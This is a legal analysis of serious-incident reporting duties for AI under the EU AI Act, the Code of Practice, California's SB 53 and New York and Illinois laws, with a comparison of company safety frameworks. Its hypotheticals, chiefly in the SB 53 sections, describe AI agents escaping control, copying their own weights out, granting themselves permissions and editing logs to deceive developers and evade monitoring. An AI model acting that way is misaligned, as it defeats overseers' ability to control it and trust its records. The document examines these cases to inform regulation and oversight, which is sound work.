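Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or border control, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, lift or toy. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national body that supervises products, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately.

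A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If a hospital can't reach the company that made its diagnostic system, for example, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to Freshfields, the changes the Commission warns against include overwriting datasets and modifying log files.

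Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce it only a year later. The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

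The 2026 amendments complicated the division of responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, safety components of critical infrastructure, and systems provided by police forces or banks. Providers of high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office must report serious incidents to it instead of to national authorities.

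Suppose a model developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, and the tool rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity. The developer reports to the AI Office. If an independent software company had built the same tool on the same model, that company would report to a national authority. The model's developer might then also have to report the event to the AI Office under Article 55, if it found out about it.

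### Applying a system definition to a model

Article 55 covers models but relies on this definition, which was written for AI systems. The mismatch causes little trouble for many accidents, because a model can harm people only as part of a system. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the chatbot is the system, and the model's part in the harm is easy to describe.

The theft of a model's weights is harder to classify. The thief copies a file, and every system that runs on the model continues to perform as planned. The theft also causes none of the four harms by itself, although it could make all of them more likely. Misuse is hard to classify for a similar reason, since a model that writes effective malware for a criminal is not malfunctioning in any ordinary sense.

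The definition also fits poorly with the scale of the systemic risks in the Act. Recital 110 describes these risks in terms of major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, and includes reasonably foreseeable effects. A serious incident can be as small as one person's hospital stay, but it must already have happened. A model with hundreds of millions of users may well contribute to many individual harms of that size, including psychological ones. Read literally, the definition means that the AI Office would receive reports of these harms but not of a nearly successful attempt to shut down a power grid.

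The Commission's draft guidance does not resolve these problems. Freshfields notes that it applies only to Article 73, so even its explanation of "serious" has no official standing for models with systemic risk. In a separate alert on the Code of Practice, Latham & Watkins (2025) lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Companies therefore have a lot of room to interpret the duty themselves. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not two other incidents, which suggests a fairly narrow interpretation.

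Article 2(8) creates another difficulty by excluding research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It also doesn't cover internal tests of a model already on the EU market, because they no longer come before release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the exclusion puts testing beyond the Act's reach, but the text doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Their argument is much stronger for a model that the company has never released, at least while the test stays inside a simulated environment.

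### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting the one-sentence duty in Article 55. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, hosts a copy of that part of the Code online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. They also commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to making it easier for users and downstream companies to report them.

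The Code's deadlines apply if the "involvement" of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. This wording, which leaves out the word "malfunctioning", covers harm that occurs in another company's product and harm that occurs without anything going wrong inside the model.

Commitment 9 also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which Article 3(49) doesn't mention. This includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether an outsider steals the weights or the model copies itself out of secure storage. The Code's glossary counts unauthorised access to the weights as exfiltration, even if nobody transfers them elsewhere.

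| | Article 73: high-risk AI systems | Commitment 9: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
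| When the period starts | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved; a final report within 60 days after that |

The deadlines in both columns are maximums. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. It is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and it is the only item in the Article 73 column that does not require actual harm.

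The two periods can start weeks apart. Suppose a hospital learns on March 1 that a diagnostic system contributed to a patient's death, but the developer of the underlying model learns on March 20 that its model was involved. Under Article 73, the ten days may start when the hospital learns this, so a report could be due by March 11. Under the Code, the model developer would have until March 30. The Code's starting point is fairer to a developer that can't see how others use its model, but slow communication between companies then delays the report to the AI Office.

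The Code is unclear on whether companies must report a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the four harms. Under its glossary, a definition in Article 3 of the Act prevails over any competing interpretation. On a strict reading, a theft of model weights is therefore not a serious incident until it causes a listed harm, and the five-day limit only shortens the deadline for reporting breaches that do. On the other reading, signatories have agreed to report serious breaches even without a listed harm. This fits the Code's purpose better, and the explicit mention of stolen weights would otherwise have very little effect. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the statute, so a company would probably be safer relying on the strict reading in court.

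The question matters less if the breach exposes many people's personal data, because the exposure may infringe data protection obligations and so count as harm to fundamental rights. Whether a breach exposes such data depends on what the attackers happen to find. Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

A signatory's first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. California requires only a short description. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and safeguard failures that contributed, and any connected patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses, but only those related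 to an incident that caused harm.

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). One criticism from act legal is that the template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice.

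Providers that haven't signed the Code have none of these fixed deadlines, only the Act's "without undue delay".

### Did the 2026 amendments postpone Article 73?

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that Article 73 depends on, but did not expressly postpone Article 73 itself. The Act has applied since August 2, 2026, with listed exceptions that include Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions.

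Going by the text alone, the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems is therefore already in force. However, Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not yet apply. Until it does, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 73 therefore covers none.

This argument seems stronger than the literal one. Under the amended Article 72, the Commission has until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. That deadline is three months before the first postponed date, which suggests that legislators expected the Chapter IX duties to matter only from that postponed date on. Law firms have also described the change broadly. Cooley (2026) refers to "deadline extensions for high-risk AI system obligations", and National Law Review (2026)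 to a deferral of obligations for many such systems.

The original Act was clearer, at least for AI in regulated products. It delayed the classification rule "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which would naturally include incident reports. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of sections, and its drafters may not have considered Article 73. A provider of a hiring tool probably has no enforceable duty to report before December 2, 2027, but a cautious provider would report a death anyway. Models with systemic risk are unaffected because the Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 55.

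### Overlap with other EU reporting duties

One event can require reports under several EU laws. If a faulty AI system leaks patients' records, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance treats this as a separate duty that can apply alongside a report under Article 73 of the AI Act. The draft template for high-risk systems has a field where the provider can list its other reports about the same event.

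Article 73 limits the duplication for some high-risk systems. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to "equivalent" reporting obligations in another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Freshfields names CER, NIS2 and the financial sector's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as laws that can have this effect.

For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is the system's provider and already has to report major technical failures under DORA. If the system crashes, the bank reports to its financial supervisor under DORA alone, but if the system turns out to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the AI Act requires a report as well. The limit may not help an independent software company that sells the same system to banks, because the company might have no equivalent duty. The Act doesn't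 explain what makes two duties equivalent, and laws that share a deadline may still cover different harms.

As DLA Piper points out, NIS2 and CER concern whether an essential service has been compromised, whatever the cause, while the AI Act concerns whether AI might be the cause. An electricity company can therefore report a blackout under NIS2 within days, long before anyone knows that an AI provider's software contributed to it.

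For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act similarly requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The provider reports harm to patients under the Medical Device Regulation, which defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that led, "might have led or might lead" to death or a serious deterioration in health. The provider of a diagnostic system that almost kills a patient must therefore report the incident, but the provider of an emergency-call system covered only by the AI Act does not have to report a near miss.

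Article 55 has no comparable limit. If a model provider's weights and customer data are stolen in the same attack, the provider may have to notify the AI Office, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority, each with its own form and deadline. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would simplify the EU's fragmented duties to report cybersecurity incidents, and it has since proposed a single portal for these reports.

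## What is a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois?

California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. The three states define the phrase in almost identical words. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes, so it was the only one of the three laws in force during 2026. Its enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of event:

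- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such deception

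Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

All four require a frontier model, however bad the outcome. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models running on local machines to power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. If a criminal released such a worm and people died, nobody would have to report it unless the model's training had passed the compute threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, but New York's law has no such clause.

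### Stolen weights and loss of control

The items on stolen weights and loss of control both require "death or bodily injury". A minor injury to one person is enough, but property damage doesn't count. The word "bodily" probably also excludes psychological harm, which the EU's draft guidance includes when it is serious. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and erases the records of a thousand companies, that isn't a critical safety incident under the loss-of-control item. It probably is one if the agent erases one hospital's records and a patient falls ill after being given the wrong drug as a result.

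The injury requirement can delay a report of stolen weights by months or prevent it altogether. If thieves copy a model's weights in January and use the model in October to help poison someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in October. Even then, the developer has to discover both the poisoning and its connection to the stolen copy. A government that wanted to help recover the weights or warn other developers about the method of attack would have needed to know about the theft in January.

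SB 53 has a second, slightly broader definition in its whistleblower provisions. There, the item on weights covers any foundation model and includes "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't extend the duty to report. The protected employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who guards a smaller model's weights against theft can therefore have whistleblower protection even though the developer wouldn't have to report the theft.

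The Legislature included property damage in one definition and left it out of the other. The difference may be left over from drafting, but it makes the injury requirement harder to dispute, because a court is unlikely to read property damage into the reporting duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the narrower definition for both purposes.

None of the three laws defines "loss of control". Their definitions of catastrophic risk refer to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests some active behaviour by the model. "Loss of control" could be broader and include cases where the developer's stop command fails. New York's financial regulator may be able to clarify the phrase, because it can make rules under the state's law. The law firm alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier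 AI Developers* (DWT, 2026) points out that California's agency has no comparable general power.

### What is a catastrophic risk?

Two of the four items depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in all three states. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

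Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Harm to people is not combined with property damage, so an accident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data and trade secrets, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. If a cyberattack cut a bank's market value by $5 billion and destroyed $200 million of its data, only the $200 million would count.

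The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
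- evades the control of its developer or user

These routes leave out some large harms. The route for cyberattacks doesn't cover a criminal gang directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because a human is supervising the attack. The route for weapons has no such limit and covers a model that helps a human attacker. The routes also leave out ordinary error. A model that gave thousands of patients the same dangerous advice could injure far more than 50 people without helping to make a weapon, committing a crime or evading anyone's control.

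The single-incident rule is difficult to apply to software because the laws don't define "incident". Suppose copies of one model defraud 2,000 companies of $1 million each, for a total of $2 billion. If the copies act over one weekend as part of a coordinated campaign, the fraud looks like a single incident. If they act independently over a year, it looks more like 2,000 small incidents, and the risk of it would not count as catastrophic under these laws.

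The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A textbook containing the same instructions would therefore count as a source, but a competitor's chatbot would not. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, as well as harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions apply only to catastrophic risk, so they don't affect the items on stolen weights and loss of control.

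### Does the harm have to reach the full threshold?

The laws don't make clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent, killing 12 people in an attack that could have killed hundreds. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model did what its user asked and didn't deceive its developer, so the other three parts of the definition don't apply. The developer must report the attack only if "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" can include 12 deaths.

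On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only if the catastrophe itself happens. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, and people ordinarily say a risk has materialised when that outcome occurs. The broader reading would also make the loss-of-control item almost redundant. Evading control is one of the three routes to catastrophic risk, so any damage by an escaped model that might have caused a catastrophe would already be reportable, and legislators would have had little reason to require an injury in the loss-of-control item.

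The item's wording supports the broader reading, because it refers only to "harm" and gives no number. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and its findings stress that authorities should learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report would do little to serve that purpose if it were required only after more than 50 people had been killed or seriously injured. The authorities would almost certainly know about the disaster already, though perhaps not about the model's role in it.

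The stricter reading seems more likely to succeed in court, mainly because the broader one would make the loss-of-control item largely redundant. The stricter reading also fits the California official's statement that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold, though the official may have had other grounds. A sensible developer would report the nerve agent attack anyway, but failing to report it might well be legal.

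### Deception without harm

The item on deception is the only one that could give a state early warning, but it applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not cover an agent that lies to a customer, tricks another company's staff into giving it a password, or breaks out of a test environment without hiding what it is doing.

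The exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". If a developer tests whether a model will secretly switch off its monitoring, and the model does so, the developer has no duty to report. But if the test was meant to measure hacking skill and the model unexpectedly falsified its activity logs, the exclusion would not cover that deception.

The developer must then decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose a model doing routine programming work inside the company gives itself extra permissions and edits the logs to conceal this, and an engineer notices an hour later. One company might conclude that a model that evades monitoring is more likely to cause a catastrophe, while another might conclude that the monitoring worked and that nothing about the episode suggests mass casualties. The laws don't set a baseline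 or specify how large an increase is material. A rise from one in a million to two in a million could therefore count as material because the risk doubled, or as immaterial because it is still very small.

In practice, this gives a great deal of discretion to the developer, which has the most to lose from a report. An outside agency could challenge the developer's judgement only if it learned of the episode another way, for example from an employee.

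### How the figures changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

The American thresholds for harm have changed several times since 2024, and the number of people and the amount of money they require have not always risen or fallen together.

| Text | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (California, 2024; vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, draft of February 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
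| RAISE Act as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 and enacted text | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois law (2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047's threshold, "critical harm", covered weapons, autonomous crime and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which the model gave a human attacker precise instructions. A series of attacks could count together, and a catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no catch-all, and its cyberattack provision applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text kept only "incident". The number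 of casualties required was halved during drafting, but other changes narrowed the definition.

Lobbying explains at least some of the narrowing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the law.

For incident reporting, the change in what triggers a report matters more than the figures. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if they hurt no one. Examples included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested. SB 53 requires harm for every kind of incident except deception by a model, where increased risk is still enough.

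*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, regards the narrower approach as a mistake. OpenAI has also called for the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has since ordered new safety rules that revive parts of it (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

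### The New York definition that never took effect

New York's original RAISE Act followed SB 1047. It used the term "safety incident", which meant either a known case of critical harm or one of four other kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These were:

- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
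- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

The act would have given a large developer 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current amounts. The act would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted shortly after the act passed.

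When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum quoted by DWT that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article. The New York Legislature copied the new definition of a critical safety incident word for word from California's.

Under the original text, a developer would probably have had to tell the state within three days if someone stole the weights of a model capable of helping to make biological weapons, because the theft itself would have been evidence of increased risk. Under the present text, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The same is true of an agent that openly copies itself to an outside server without deceiving its developer.

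Hochul's complaint about the specificity of the original wording was reasonable. "Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is no more precise than California's "materially increased catastrophic risk", and unauthorised use of a popular model happens constantly. But the legislature could have made the definition more specific without requiring an injury. For example, it could have required a report of every theft of a frontier model's weights. Such thefts are easy to recognise and should be rare.

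### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, foreign and voluntary approaches up to June 2026, found that US states disagree on key definitions and scope. California, New York and Illinois are an exception when it comes to critical safety incidents, where their remaining differences are mostly procedural.

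| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
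| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
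| First summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

Illinois's duty to report incidents should apply from the beginning of 2027, when the law takes effect, because the section on incident reports has no separate start date. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* gives a later start date, January 1, 2028, for safety frameworks and independent audits.

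The date a deadline is counted from can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer finds altered logs on March 1, has good reason by March 3 to believe that its model deceived it in a reportable way, and confirms this on March 20. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on March 6. In California, it is due 15 days after "discovering" the incident, a term the law doesn't define. If discovery means confirmation, the California report is due on April 4, 29 days after the other two. Since the definitions of an incident match, a company that operates in all three states will probably prepare one report and send it to all three by the earliest deadline.

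The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already fit one of the four items. If an agent has escaped and is about to disable a hospital's ventilators, the loss-of-control item does not apply until someone is hurt. The laws therefore do not require the developer to warn anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way they describe. When the rule does apply, the developer must warn whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the agency that receives ordinary reports.

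The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's statute sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, though DWT's alert describes fines "starting at" that amount. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the most it can pay for a first failure to report is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum fine is at least 3 percent. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a company hurt by an unreported incident can't use these laws to claim it.

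Federal rules could eventually replace the state reporting duties. Each state allows developers to comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, once the state agency has designated it. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports. California and Illinois would not, so their agencies might stop receiving reports from developers that chose this option. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

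### Who sees the reports?

The reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the people or companies that the incident affected.

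Members of the public can also file reports, which matters when the victim notices an attack before the developer does. But in the codified text on Counsel Stack, California's office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, so a company that detected an intruding agent and reported it would have no assurance that an official would read the report.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, California's law requires the office to send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first should cover 2026. The office doesn't have to publish a running count of the reports it receives. There are so few frontier developers that the office will find it difficult to keep them anonymous if it gives much detail, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity,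 public safety or national security. Because the definition excludes most events without injuries, a low total would reveal little about how often models escaped control or thieves obtained weights. It could also mean that companies had failed to recognise or report incidents.

Unlike California's summaries, New York's and Illinois's must also include other information relevant to the safety of frontier models and any recommended changes to the law. The agencies could therefore discuss near misses they learn of, even if no developer had a duty to report them.

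Even a complete set of reports may not explain what went wrong. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, asks for a final report with a root cause analysis. Ziosi says one task California still has to address is getting enough information on serious incidents to the government.

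*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for published safety frameworks, which outsiders can compare with what a company does, but a less persuasive one for incident reports, which outsiders can't read. The definition of a critical safety incident is also a fixed rule, and legislators wrote it before agents had broken into another company's systems.

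## How do companies and voluntary commitments define severe harm?

AI companies began defining severe harm more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

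Unlike a legislature writing a reporting law, a company uses its definition of harm to decide, before anything has gone wrong, which capabilities to test for and when to hold a model back. Most definitions in company frameworks therefore concern what a model could do, and few concern past events.

### How much harm counts as severe?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if these mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, they are 40 and 200 times the state laws' thresholds for catastrophic risk (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage). The company says that a high threshold gives the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

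Suppose a model attacked hospital networks on its own and 300 patients died. The death toll would be six times the states' threshold for harm to people, but it wouldn't count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's definition is broader in that it counts any kind of economic damage. For example, an attack that stopped card payments for a month might cost hundreds of billions of dollars in lost trade but destroy very little property.

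Severity is one of five criteria a capability must meet before OpenAI makes it a "tracked category", which the company measures for every release the framework covers. There must also be a plausible route to the harm, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and older tools, such as those of 2021, must not have been able to produce the same outcome. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a lower "research" group.

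The measurability test makes sense for a threshold, since one that nobody can test is not much use. But it also means that a danger can get less attention because the science of measuring it is immature.

In May 2026 OpenAI adopted a second definition with much lower numbers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. (SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The framework probably omits them as shorthand, since it adopts the statutory meaning elsewhere.) OpenAI acknowledges that its older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, but still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

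The 2026 legal document also covers harmful manipulation, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI had dropped this category in April 2025, when it decided to handle manipulation mainly through its terms of service, for instance by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 2026 document sets no thresholds for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

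Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures for deaths or damage. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A nerve agent attack that killed 60 people would pass the threshold in California's SB 53 but would hardly count as destabilising global systems. For legislation, however, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's in proposals published in June 2026.

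The frameworks that the other three companies published in 2025 were just as varied. xAI's, from August, focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September, used "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It put no figure on severe harm. Under Meta's, from February, the company started with catastrophic outcomes and assessed whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that led to one. The companies haven't settled on a common definition, though OpenAI credits Meta's text as a partial source for its own five tests.

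### Capability levels in place of harm

A developer can't observe the harm a model will do before releasing it, but it can test the model's capabilities. The frameworks therefore express severe harm as capability thresholds. OpenAI has two levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing risks and require safeguards before release. "Critical" capabilities create a new kind of threat and require safeguards during development too. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, which only partly overlap with OpenAI's.

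| Capability | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training, where the weapon could cause catastrophic damage |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could make a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
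| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened systems without human help | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
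| Sabotage by a misaligned model | No threshold; a research category | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of automated AI research look similar but can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic's second test requires twice the expected rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. If a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's speed test requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. If AI made a company's research three times as fast, the company would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test, though it might meet OpenAI's separate test of a superhuman research agent.

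Detailed thresholds still leave a lot to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold. OpenAI calls its threshold decisions holistic and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

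Capability thresholds have an advantage over the compute thresholds in the laws because they can cover a dangerous model however little computation went into it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated Astra the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. That designation did not depend on whether training had passed 10^26 operations.

### Which companies define an incident?

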